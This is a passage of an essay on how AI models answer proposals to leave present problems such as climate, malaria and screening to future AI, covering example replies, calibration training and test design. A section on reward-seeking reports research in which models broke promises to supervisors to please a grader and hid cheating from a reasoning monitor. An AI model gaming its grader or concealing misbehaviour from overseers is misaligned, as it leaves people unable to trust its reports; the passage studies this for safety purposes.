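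| I'd be readier to delay a project if a year's wait would tell you something specific, such as whether a cheaper design works in a pilot plant. | Tells her what would change the advice |
| My information about AI may be a year old and my developer profits from optimism about it, so ask your analysts to check the 25% before you put it in a budget. | Discloses the likely direction of the error and gives her a way to deal with it |
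| If you send me the list of projects, I can sort them by payback period, and you can decide which savings are worth making. | Offers further help and leaves the decision to her |

The 25% is a rough estimate. It would be 49% if both of its parts were 70%, and 9% if both were 30%. The advice about the grid holds across that range, because plants that AI helps to design will need power lines too. The advice about slow-paying power projects is less certain, so her analysts should spend their time on that.

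An overclaiming assistant might write, "AI is transforming energy research, and clean power will probably be far cheaper by the mid-2030s, so pausing now could save billions." Each clause is defensible, but the reply omits construction, the emissions during the pause, and any reason for her to doubt the forecast.

A dismissive one might write: "AI can't build power lines, and technology companies have been making promises like this for years. Don't gamble with the climate." This reply protects the grid, but it could lead her to commit to equipment that will soon be obsolete. She came because she has to save money, and the reply doesn't help her do that.

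### The malaria donor

The donor asks whether to buy nets this year or invest his money until AI has produced something better. His question is harder, because his fund can grow while he waits. A good reply might read:

> I'd spend most of the money on nets this year. A drug or vaccine designed with AI would still have to pass its trials and reach people, so I'd put the chance that one will have prevented 100,000 malaria deaths by the end of 2035 at perhaps 3%, though you could defend 10%. Meanwhile, malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. Interest is a better reason to wait, since at 5% a year your fund would grow by 63% in ten years. But larger donors may have paid for the cheapest programs by then, which would make each life more expensive for you to save. If you find good evidence that the cost of saving a life will stay flat, waiting looks much better. You could also split the fund.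 How to weigh lives saved now against lives saved later is up to you.

The reply opens with a recommendation. The second sentence makes a claim that researchers could later assess, with a range and the steps that make the number small. The sentence about deaths reminds him who the delay harms, without accusing him of anything.

The assistant then raises the best argument against its own advice. If saving a life costs $5,000 today and the price stays flat, ten years of interest would let the same money save 1.6 people. A 3% chance that AI cuts the price to $500 would add only 0.4 to the expected number of people saved. A 10% chance would add 1.5, but only if governments and richer donors had not already funded such a cheap remedy, which seems unlikely. The donor's choice therefore depends more on the future price of saving a life than on AI. A 5% annual rise in that price would cancel the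 interest exactly, so the assistant tells him to look for evidence about costs.

The last sentence leaves him with a moral question that more data won't settle, and mentions a compromise. The reply includes no disclosure, because bias in favor of AI would have made the 3% too high, and a lower figure would only strengthen the advice to buy nets. The range up to 10% allows for the possibility that 3% is too low.

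An assistant that overclaims might tell the donor there is a 30% chance of a remedy at a tenth of the price, so each $5,000 would save about six people if he waits. This would look rigorous because the arithmetic is right, but the 30% is wrong. A dismissive assistant might answer that children are dying now and AI hype won't save them. A donor who has already thought about interest would notice that this ignores his best argument and might stop listening.

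### The patient

The person due for bowel cancer screening would rather skip it and suggests that AI will soon find cancer in a drop of blood or cure it at any stage.

> I'd keep the appointment. Screening can catch some growths before they turn into cancer. AI may well make bowel cancer much easier to detect within ten years, but a future test can't find a growth today. If it's the procedure that puts you off, you could ask the clinic about alternatives, such as a stool test you can do at home. If you've noticed any bleeding or a lasting change in your bowel habits, you should see a doctor soon instead of waiting for screening. It's your decision, and I can help you write down some questions for the clinic.

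The reply gives its advice in four words. It then acknowledges the reasonable part of the forecast and explains why that doesn't affect this year's appointment, using words instead of a percentage because no plausible percentage would change the advice. It suggests alternatives because the real problem is probably that the person dreads the procedure. It mentions symptoms because screening is meant for people who have none, and someone looking for reasons to put off a test may also be putting off a visit to the doctor. The reply ends by offering help without pressure.

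The overclaiming reply would be something like, "You're right, AI is changing everything, and one missed round is unlikely to matter." The second half is true for most people, since most people who go for screening don't have cancer. But nobody knows in advance whether they do, which is why they get tested.

A dismissive assistant might call cancer blood tests science fiction and skipping screening irresponsible. American regulators approved a blood test for bowel cancer in 2024, although it misses most precancerous growths. A patient who had read about the test would have good reason to distrust the rest of the reply.

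### A case where waiting is right

The head of a national weather service is thinking of paying clerks $400,000 to type up handwritten rainfall records from before 1940. Climate researchers would like to use the records, and she estimates that each year of delay would cost about $20,000 in lost research. Her staff tested current models on 200 sample pages, and the best one misread 6% of the figures, compared with 15% for the best model a year ago. She needs an error rate below 1%, and correcting a model's draft by hand would take almost as long as typing the records from scratch.

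> I'd wait, but I'd photograph the pages now. If errors keep falling at last year's rate, AI's error rate will drop below 1% in about two years, and I think there's roughly a 50% chance it gets there by the end of 2028. AI could then do the job for around $40,000. A two-year delay would cost you about $40,000 in lost research, so waiting makes sense if that chance is better than 11%. I'd also test each new model on the same 200 pages, and reconsider hiring the clerks if there's no improvement by the end of 2027. You know better than I do whether anyone will need the records sooner.

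Photographing the pages comes first because the decay of the paper is the only harm here that nobody could undo. The forecast uses her own test results, which are better evidence than a general index of AI ability. At last year's rate the error would fall from 6% to 2.4% and then to just under 1%, so even odds are about right. The 11% is the $40,000 she risks divided by the $360,000 she might save. The advice would still hold if the forecast were four times too high, so the assistant doesn't need to mention its maker's profits. She learns something by repeating the test while she waits, and the 2027 check keeps a short delay from becoming permanent. The last sentence is there because she may know of a deadline that the assistant doesn't.

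Here, an assistant that overclaimed by telling her AI could read the records today would instead lead her to act too early and put thousands of wrong figures into climate research. A dismissive assistant would tell her that AI is unreliable with old handwriting. That is true of this sample, but acting on it would cost her $400,000 when she has an even chance of paying $40,000.

### Steering, paternalism and the cost of caution

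A critic might say that a national budget is a political matter, and that an assistant with millions of users should not tell a minister which parts to protect. This is partly right. The 40% increase in emissions is arithmetic, but the advice to keep paying for the grid assumes that she wants to cut emissions. That is fair to assume of someone who runs a clean power budget, but the assistant should drop the assumption if she shows other priorities. Technical inputs can be political too, such as the value assigned to the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, so the assistant should show her which value it used and let her change it.

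One could test for partisanship by reversing the politics. Suppose another minister wants to stop building prisons because AI will reduce crime. The assistant should ask him the same questions about dates, delivery and the consequences of waiting. If it asks them only of people who want to cut climate budgets, the critic is right. Refusing to discuss the subject wouldn't be neutral either. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI called such refusals a form of agenda because they favor the status quo.

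The charge of paternalism applies most strongly to the patient's case, because an adult is entitled to skip a test and this one was hoping for reassurance. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) asks models both to help people make their own decisions and to give critical feedback when appropriate. The assistant can do both by raising its concern once and then helping. If the patient has decided to skip this round, the assistant can offer to set a reminder for the next one.

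Similarly, if the minister has decided on the cut and wants a speech to announce it, the assistant should write her a good speech. OpenAI takes the same approach to a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and treats a lecture on ethics as the wrong response. The assistant should still tell the minister if the draft presents a 25% chance as a certainty, because the audience won't have seen the conversation and may rely on what they hear.

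Respect for the user's choice is a weaker reason to defer when other people bear the harm, as in the donor's case. But the donor is free to give nothing, and if the assistant kept pressing him, he might fund fewer nets. Stating the harm to the families clearly, once, seems about right.

Caution about AI can also lead to deaths. The results of the Swedish breast screening trial imply that, of every 1,000 women with cancer who attend, radiologists with AI find the cancer in about 67 more than radiologists without it. If a hospital put off buying the software because an assistant had called medical AI unproven, it would be delaying something that already works. The assistant should weigh the harm of that delay as carefully as the harm of waiting for later models.

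The same objection applies to research. Suppose a donor could give $10m to an AI project seeking a malaria vaccine. At $5,000 a life, the same money spent on nets would save 2,000 people. If the vaccine would end malaria, getting it one year sooner would save about 600,000, so the project is the better choice if the donation has more than a 1 in 300 chance of bringing the vaccine forward by a year. An assistant that had only learned to recommend nets would never make the comparison. But funding the project is a way of working on the problem now, unlike leaving the money in an investment account until AI is ready, which does nothing to bring the vaccine closer.

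## How calibrated and disinterested answers could be trained

A developer who wanted answers like these would have to train the assistant to give probabilities that match how often the predicted events happen, and advice that doesn't change merely because the technology in question is AI. Researchers have methods for both, and some work well on questions with known answers. The experiments used trivia, mathematics, coding and news rather than proposals to defer problems to future AI, so applying the methods to those proposals is only a suggestion.

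### Rewarding honest probabilities

The Brier score, the squared penalty described earlier, is lowest on average when a forecaster states the true probability. If the true chance is 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an average score of 0.21, while stating 0.8 gives 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.8², or 0.46.

Developers can use this score in reinforcement learning, which works roughly as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at a question with a known answer. Each attempt contains some reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence.
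2. A program checks the answers and gives each attempt a reward.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for that question.
4. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that above-average attempts become more likely and the others less likely.
5. It repeats this for thousands of questions.

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this grading teaches models to guess. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change how it scores the tests that dominate leaderboards,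 because adding more tests for made-up facts would leave the incentive to guess in place.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward. They proved that a model can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, even though doing so avoids the penalty. An answer with probability *p* of being right, stated with confidence *p*, scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, so a 60% answer averages 0.36 and a deliberate error scores 0. Under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, a model could gain from a deliberate error, because it would still score 0 while a 60% answer would average about −0.07.

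They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from most of the questions. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten bands of confidence.

| | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error |
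|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On unfamiliar questions, ordinary training made calibration worse, and the Brier penalty roughly halved the calibration error. Confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 21 percentage points, and a question about malaria in 2035 is less like the training questions than any of the test sets were.

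The calibration error of 0.03 is also weak evidence that the model could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gave 62% as its confidence every time would have had a calibration error near zero on the similar questions, and a Brier penalty of about 0.24. The trained model's penalty was 0.21, so it had learned only a little about which of its answers were right. An assistant could likewise learn the average success rate of new technologies and repeat it for every project. Its answers would be calibrated, but they wouldn't help a minister decide which projects to postpone.

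### Learning from forecasts that come true or don't

The same reward works for forecasts once the outcome is known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on about 100,000 true-or-false questions about past events, 90,000 of them synthetic, and gave them news articles from before the date of each forecast. The best version, which combined seven training runs, had an average Brier penalty of 0.190 on recent questions and significantly outperformed much larger models. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the model's skill is real but moderate.

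*FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model on its forecasts of live events. The system stores each forecast with the reasoning behind it, waits for the outcome, then calculates the reward and updates the model. The answer can't leak because the event hasn't happened when the model makes its forecast, but this also means that training has to wait for events to happen.

Luck is a problem for both methods. If the evidence supports 30% and a model says 40%, its penalty is on average only 0.01 higher than if it had said 30%, while chance typically moves that difference by about 0.09 on a single question. Detecting the bias at two standard errors takes around 340 independent questions. If models inflated a forecast of 26% by three points, as they would if they treated AI's prospects the way they treat AI salaries, it would take about 3,500. The real numbers would be higher because most forecasts about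 AI depend on the same underlying progress and so tend to come true or fail together.

### Does learning to judge an ability change it?

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before trying a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. To find out which problems a model could solve, the researchers gave it five attempts at each. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if the model got it right at least once, but required three correct answers for multiple-choice science questions, which are easier to guess.

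The study compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy the correct verdict, with or without a written explanation. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own explanation and verdict, and received a reward of +1 if the verdict was correct and −1 otherwise.

Models trained on bare verdicts kept, on average, only 33.7% of their original problem-solving performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. In one science run, the model's verdicts increasingly matched the original labels while its ability declined, so it was learning to describe an ability it no longer had. Training models to copy explanations as well as verdicts did less damage. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept about 100% of their performance. When the researchers retested individual problems, 4.5% had moved between solvable and unsolvable, fewer than the 5.4% they expected from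 chance alone.

Whether a model loses skills when it is trained to assess itself depends on the training method. Training it to give bare verdicts can also be made safer. Fine-tuning that changed fewer weights preserved at least 99% of mathematics performance, though the model judged problems less accurately than one trained with reinforcement learning.

The trained judgment was partly specific to each model. On coding problems, which the models hadn't trained on, each model's decisions tracked its own success more closely than that of an unrelated model. When the researchers attached the judgment trained for an 8-billion-parameter model to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the smaller model's acceptance rate was about 11 percentage points too high. Some overconfidence also remained. After training in mathematics, the smaller model accepted 83% of the coding problems and solved 58% at the first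 attempt.

This kind of training would help an assistant answer questions such as whether AI can read a weather service's handwritten records today. It can't be applied to questions about later models, because the labels come from having the model try the problem, and later models don't exist yet. An assistant that judged its successors by its own limits would probably underestimate what they could do.

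### Claims that nobody can grade yet

Developers can't wait until 2035 to find out whether a forecast was right before using it in training. They would need substitutes for the actual outcome, and each one below has a weakness.

Short-dated forecasts are the most obvious training material. Whether a public model will reach 185 on the Epoch index by the end of 2027, for example, will be known within about a year. But training mostly on benchmark forecasts would improve the part of the malaria forecast that matters least, since most of the uncertainty lay in trials and delivery. Developers could instead ask whether a given vaccine will report positive phase 2 results by June, or whether a country will connect as much wind power this year as its grid operator planned. These questions also resolve soon, and they are about the steps that usually cause the delay.

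A model trained on short deadlines might still learn that dramatic things don't happen. If a breakthrough has a 5% chance each year, its chance in the next month is about 0.4%, so "almost certainly not" will nearly always earn a good score, even though the chance over ten years is 40%. Developers would have to include deadlines of different lengths, and even then the model would have to extrapolate from two-year deadlines to ten-year ones.

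Developers can grade whether a model's related probabilities are consistent without waiting for the outcome. Suppose a developer asks a model in one conversation how likely it is that an AI-designed malaria vaccine will be in wide use by 2035, and in another how likely it is that none will be. The model gives 70% and 50%, which add up to 120%. Taking ten percentage points off each would lower its total Brier penalty whether the vaccine arrives (from 0.34 to 0.32) or not (from 0.74 to 0.72).

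A developer could do the same with discovery and deployment. If a model gives an 80% chance of discovery, a 50% chance of deployment after discovery, and a 60% chance of a working solution, the last figure should be 40%, the product of the first two. Training could penalize the 20-point gap, but the model could also close it by raising deployment to 75%. A model can be consistent and still too optimistic throughout, so this training removes careless errors but not a steady bias. It seems most useful in combination with training on forecasts that resolve soon, because the model can then learn from outcomes to correct some of its estimates, and keeping the others consistent with them partly corrects those too.

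Past forecasts about technology combine known outcomes with long horizons, which the other substitutes do not. A developer could show a model what people knew about solar panels in 2000, or about carbon capture in 2005, and ask for a forecast. But the model has already read how both turned out. Rewarding it for "predicting" cheap solar power would mostly reward it for remembering, and might teach it to present memories as forecasts. Training a separate model only on old text would avoid this, but there is less old text, and the resulting model would be weaker than the one that talks to users and different from it.

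People remember the triumphs and the embarrassments, so a fair set of cases would include every technology in some old government report, including the dull ones. There would be few independent cases, perhaps dozens, but detecting even a ten-point bias takes hundreds. Old technologies are probably more useful as evidence about delays, such as the years between a working prototype and wide use. An assistant could start its deployment estimates from those figures and adjust them for what AI changes.

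Developers can also grade the reasoning instead of the outcome. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess may be correct and a well-supported forecast wrong, and describes recent work that uses rubrics, or marking schemes, to reward good research habits. A rubric for deferral could give credit for naming a date, separating discovery from delivery and estimating the harm from waiting. The feedback would be immediate, but a model can learn to meet every criterion and still give a poor estimate.

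### Principles and character

The methods above train accuracy, while training for impartiality usually starts from written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a model uses such principles to criticize and compare draft answers, and further training moves the assistant towards the answers that fit them best. The principles therefore guide both the writing and the grading of examples.

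In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version of a related method that companies use to shape an assistant's personality. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven characters, including a sarcastic one and one that tells hard truths for the good of humanity. A larger model answered thousands of prompts in character, while the model in training answered the same prompts without seeing the statements. Training then made the model more likely to give the larger model's answers and less likely to give its own. Finally, the model trained on 10,000 descriptions it wrote of its own character and 2,000 conversations it held with itself.

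The characters lasted better than ones created by instructions alone. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice and the trained model had to continue. A classifier's score for recognizing the character, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B after the full training and 0.79 without the final stage.

Statements for deferral proposals might include "I judge forecasts about AI by the same standards as forecasts about any other technology" and "I say so plainly when AI already does something well". These statements are unlikely to be enough. Maiya and colleagues write that character training changes manner more than content, and their classifier recognized a way of speaking, whereas impartiality is about content. An assistant could sound open-minded and fair while estimating 30% where the evidence supports 3%.

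They conclude that character training has little or no effect on general ability unless the character requires it. But after learning the character that tells hard truths, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 54.7% to 47.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Llama fell by 3 points, and Gemma 3 4B didn't get worse. All three models are small by present standards, and larger ones may behave differently, but a developer who trains an assistant to be candid should check that it hasn't become less accurate.

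### Swapping AI for another technology

Developers could use paired prompts for training as well as measurement. In one pair, the minister's question is about AI in one version and an ordinary engineering program in the other. Both versions would include an independent panel's estimate that the chance of success is 25%. The model would lose reward in proportion to the square of the difference between its two answers, and a grader would check that it had asked about construction times and the cost of waiting in both cases.

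The stated odds are essential because without them the two technologies may really differ, and a model that gave them equal chances would then be wrong. In the salary experiment, for example, the AI jobs did pay slightly more, so training models to ignore the job title would replace an overestimate with a smaller underestimate. Where the true figures are known, as they are for salaries, it is better to train on them.

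A model could also make its answers equal by becoming too optimistic about everything, so developers need to combine the swapped pairs with a Brier penalty on questions whose outcomes become known. They could swap company names in the same way, to remove the bias of a few points that some Claude models showed toward Anthropic when asked about an AI bubble. The examples should vary a lot, or the model may learn to be fair only when a question looks like half of a pair.

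### Modest words, unchanged estimates

If the people or models that grade answers tend to prefer modest forecasts about AI, training on their grades might make an assistant better calibrated. It might also teach the assistant what graders like, and an experiment on an OpenAI model suggests how different those two outcomes are.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

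A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader wanted. These were unreleased versions without safety training, and the result may not carry over from coding to conversation. But *why do models task game* reports that beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability also affect whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games its tasks, so the pattern isn't limited to one company's models.

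When a model answers questions about deferral, reward-seeking is a danger mainly in its distant forecasts. If real outcomes set the reward, a model that optimizes only for its score still has to be accurate. But no outcome exists yet for a 2035 forecast, so such a model would give whatever number it expected the grader to reward. It might give modest forecasts in training and optimistic ones to a user who obviously hopes for good news. Ordinary tests could miss this, because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty.

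Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its products, in which a grader that penalized cheating on tasks could see the model's written reasoning. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention its cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so exposing the reasoning to the penalty is the likely cause.

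A developer can avoid this effect by not grading the written reasoning, which makes sense for forecasts too. If a developer penalized a model for writing "AI will surely solve this" while working out an answer, the model might stop writing the sentence but keep the inflated estimate, and the developer would then lose the easiest way to notice the problem.

Rewarding humble phrases in the final answer carries a similar risk. "I may be wrong, but I'd say about 60%" sounds more modest than "about 20%", and it would score higher on a rubric that gave a point for admitting uncertainty. But if the evidence supports 20%, the first answer has an expected Brier score of 0.32 and the second 0.16, where lower is better. So developers should base most of the reward on the number and the advice that follows from it, and little or none on tone.

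### Training a model to belittle AI

One of the characters that Maiya and colleagues deliberately trained was a "remorseful" assistant that apologizes constantly and "downplays its skills". A developer worried about hype could train something similar by accident, for instance by collecting hundreds of overclaiming answers as bad examples and no dismissive ones. The simplest thing for a model to learn from such data is that lower estimates are better.

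Doubling the penalty when a predicted success doesn't happen would have the same effect, even if the aim were to prevent false hope, which can be fatal. A model whose true estimate is *q* would then get its best average score by stating *q*/(2 − *q*), which turns 80% into 67%, 40% into 25% and 30% into 18%. In the earlier example of a $200m project, a one-year delay is worthwhile if AI has at least a 28% chance of success. If the real chance is 40%, an assistant trained this way would say 25% and advise building at once. The minister would lose money and have no way of knowing that a safety measure was responsible.

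Giving a model credit for "I don't know" helps with trivia but can cause problems with forecasts, where nobody knows the outcome yet. If "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, a model would score best by saying it whenever its chance of being right was below 30%. That is sensible for an obscure date of birth. On the future of malaria, it would let the assistant avoid nearly every hard question, so developers should require a probability for forecasts and grade it like any other probability.

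Training a model to be modest about one subject might also make it more modest about others. Yang and colleagues found that models trained to recognize their limits in mathematics became more cautious about coding, where the caution was justified. A model that learns to decline hard problems could conceivably form a general belief that AI can't do hard things, though Yang and colleagues didn't test for that.

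The remedy is to include cases where a low estimate is wrong. Developers could ask a model whether software can help radiologists find more breast cancers, which it can. They could also ask a model whose training data ended before a famous conjecture was proved how likely AI was to settle it in 2026. Other cases could include people who should wait, like the head of the weather service with her boxes of rainfall records, and developers could mark down an assistant that told her to hire the clerks.

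## How to test an assistant on deferral proposals

A developer who has trained an assistant in these ways needs to check whether the training worked, and so do outsiders who don't want to rely on the developer's word. There seems to be no published test of how models answer when asked directly whether to leave a present problem to later AI. But researchers have already tried most of the parts of such a test, and they could be combined.

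### The nearest existing tests

The closest published test is Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025). The campaign group asked ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok the same seven questions, mostly about climate, while posing as two users. One liked scientists and trusted mainstream media, while the other disliked scientists, thought Covid-19 wasn't real and preferred online influencers. Neither expressed a view about the climate.

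Meta AI gave both users much the same answers. ChatGPT named some climate skeptics for the second user but added warnings about them. Grok gave the first user reasonable information and told the second "you'll feel policy pain long before any weather pain". It also suggested a social media post claiming that AI was cutting the cost of carbon capture by 20%. Many deferral proposals are based on similar optimism.

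The two users differed in several beliefs, so we can't tell which belief changed Grok's answers. Global Witness doesn't mention repeat runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Other tests cover related subjects. *EcoEval* (Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes) tests whether models get climate facts right, correct users' false beliefs and discuss climate policy in a balanced way. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) asks models to describe the best concrete action on the climate crisis in one sentence, then sorts the key phrases in their answers into categories. The same question would show how often models name future AI unprompted.

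### Changing one detail at a time

Paired prompts, put to the model in separate conversations, would avoid the problem with the two users because only one detail changes.

| Detail that changes | Example | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Expected solution | Later AI or fusion power, each with a stated 25% chance of making clean power a third cheaper by 2036 | The advice, and the attention to construction times and the cost of waiting |
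| Company | The next models from the assistant's own maker or from a rival | The forecast, unless the two companies' records differ |
| User's wish | "I'd love to put this off" or "I'd hate to put this off" | The forecast and the facts, though the tone can change |
| Person asking | An energy minister or a student writing an essay | The forecast, though the student may need an explanation more than advice |

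Fusion is an imperfect comparison because it is known for missing its predicted dates. A model that rates fusion's chances below the stated odds would appear to favor AI. The test should therefore also include an alternative without that reputation, such as ordinary engineering research on turbines. If the model favors AI over both, its low rating of fusion can't be the whole explanation.

The company pairs are a valid test only if the model can identify its maker, since GPT-4o's preference for itself disappeared when it was not told which model it was. Testers should therefore use the public product or give the model the company's usual instructions.

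### Cases where waiting is right

A model that always urged action would pass all of these pairs, because its answers would never differ. The test therefore also needs cases where waiting is better, ideally about half of the total, so that a model that always gives the same answer scores only about 50%.

Testers can take cases from the earlier arithmetic, such as the $200m project with its 28% threshold for a one-year delay. They can then vary only the stated chance, using 10%, 20%, 30% and so on. A good assistant should recommend acting at 10% and waiting at 50%.

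This also measures the bias as a difference in probability. Suppose a model recommends waiting for fusion only if the stated chance of success is at least 30%, but recommends waiting for AI at 20% or more. It is treating a 20% chance of AI success like a 30% chance of fusion success, and a minister's analysts could correct for that.

Some test cases, like the one about handwritten rainfall records, should not be based on a formula. Otherwise a model could pass by recognizing the payback calculation and still give poor advice to someone who describes the problem in ordinary words.

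### What to measure

The simplest measure is the share of answers that endorse delay, but these are hard to count because good advice often favors delay for some projects and not others. The earlier reply to the minister recommends protecting the grid and postponing some projects with slow returns, so a grader could reasonably count it as endorsing delay or opposing it. Testers should ask about one named project at a time, or grade each part of the budget separately.

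Testers should also record the probabilities a model states and how much these vary across repeated runs of the same question. Suppose a model's estimates average 25% over twenty runs but range from 10% to 60%. With a threshold of 28%, two ministers who asked the same question on the same day could get opposite advice. Testers should also report how many answers contain no number, because an average of the rest will be misleading if the model gives numbers only when it is confident.

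A third measure is whether the answer includes what would be lost by waiting and who would lose it. A model might mention these losses in 70% of its answers about fusion but only 45% of its answers about AI, while recommending the same thing in both. A tester who counted only recommendations would miss this difference.

Finally, testers can use the Brier score to measure the assistant's accuracy on forecasts that resolve within about a year. They should score questions about AI separately from questions about other technologies, to see whether the assistant is more optimistic about AI than events justify. Questions about benchmarks are the easiest to settle, but *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, cites research on why benchmark scores are unreliable. This gives testers another reason to include questions about drug trials and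 grid connections.

### An example with 400 pairs

Testers could give a model 400 pairs of deferral proposals, with AI as the expected solution in one version and fusion in the other, and count how often it endorses delay for each version.

| | Endorses delay for fusion | Doesn't endorse delay for fusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Endorses delay for AI** | 100 pairs | 60 pairs |
| **Doesn't endorse delay for AI** | 20 pairs | 220 pairs |

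The model endorses delay in 160 of the AI versions (40%) and 120 of the fusion versions (30%), a gap of 10 percentage points. It gives the same verdict on both versions in 320 pairs, so the gap comes entirely from the other 80.

If the name of the technology made no difference, each of those 80 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. We would expect about 40 on each side. McNemar's statistic measures how far the actual split is from that:

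(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 1,600 / 80 = 20.

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 20 or more only about once in 100,000. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 6 to 14 points. Pairing the questions makes the evidence much stronger. If the testers had asked the AI and fusion versions as two unrelated sets of 400 questions and got the same totals, the equivalent statistic would be only 8.8.

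The statistic measures how sure we can be that a gap exists, not how large it is. With ten times as many pairs and the same proportions, the statistic would be 200, but the gap would still be 10 points. Smaller gaps take more pairs to detect. If a fifth of pairs get different verdicts, a test needs about 1,700 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they won't be if the testers wrote 40 scenarios and reworded each one ten times. If rewordings of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the 400 pairs provide only as much information as about 108 independent ones, and the statistic falls from 20 to about 5.4. That is still above 3.84, but it is much weaker evidence.

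It also helps to run the fusion version twice, to see how often the model's answer changes when the prompt stays the same. If the answer changes in 40 of these repeat pairs, about 20 in each direction, chance alone could account for all 20 pairs in which the model endorsed delay only for fusion.

Even a large and certain gap may be justified. Suppose the prompts state no odds, and the model thinks AI has a 40% chance of delivering the cheap remedy and fusion has a 15% chance. If waiting is justified only when the chance is above 28%, the model should recommend waiting for AI but not for fusion.

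Testers can investigate this by running the pairs with and without stating the same odds for both cases. If stating the odds shrinks the gap from 10 points to 2, most of the gap came from the model's own forecasts, which testers have to judge against outcomes. If the gap stays at 10, the model is treating equal odds differently, which is much harder to defend. The difference could still be justified, for example because a year's wait teaches more about a fast-moving field like AI than about fusion, but the model should be able to give that reason when asked.

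### Who grades the answers?

Experts could grade the answers, but they disagree about AI. Suppose an answer gives AI a 25% chance of making clean power much cheaper. A grader who agrees with Dotson that AI can't fix most of the reasons for missed climate targets might fail it because 25% seems too high, while an engineer at an AI company might fail it because 25% seems too low. Averaging their grades wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

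It seems better to have experts check the parts of an answer they know about. An energy economist can check the emissions figures, and a trial specialist can check whether five years is long enough for a malaria vaccine. The long-range forecast has no right answer yet, so testers could compare it with the range of forecasts from a mixed panel. When graders have to judge an answer as a whole, testers should publish the optimists' and skeptics' grades separately.

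Testers also need to check that graders agree on simpler questions, such as whether an answer endorses delay. Suppose two graders agree on 80 answers out of 100, and each marks 30 of the 100 as endorsing delay. They would be expected to agree on 58 by chance (0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is mediocre, and probably means the instructions need to define delay more clearly.

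A model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it may share the bias that the test is meant to detect. Model judges tend to prefer AI-written text, and if an AI job title can raise a salary estimate, the word "AI" might also raise a grade. Random errors do less damage than biased ones. A judge that gets 5% of verdicts wrong in each direction shrinks a 10-point gap to 9. A judge that wrongly sees an endorsement of delay in an extra 5% of the answers about AI creates a gap of about 5 points where none exists. To guard against this, a program could replace the technology's name with "technology X" before the judge reads the answer, though other details, such as a mention of reactors, would sometimes reveal the technology.

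*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a way to check an automated scoring system when nobody has the right answers. The researchers compared ordinary models with versions altered to remove their refusals. With the more reliable combinations of models, the altered version scored higher than the ordinary one on a scale called "concerning" more than 99% of the time. Testers of deferral could tell one copy of a model to exaggerate what AI will do and another to dismiss it, then see whether the judge can tell them from the original. If it can't, it shouldn't be used to grade subtler differences.

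### Users who keep pushing

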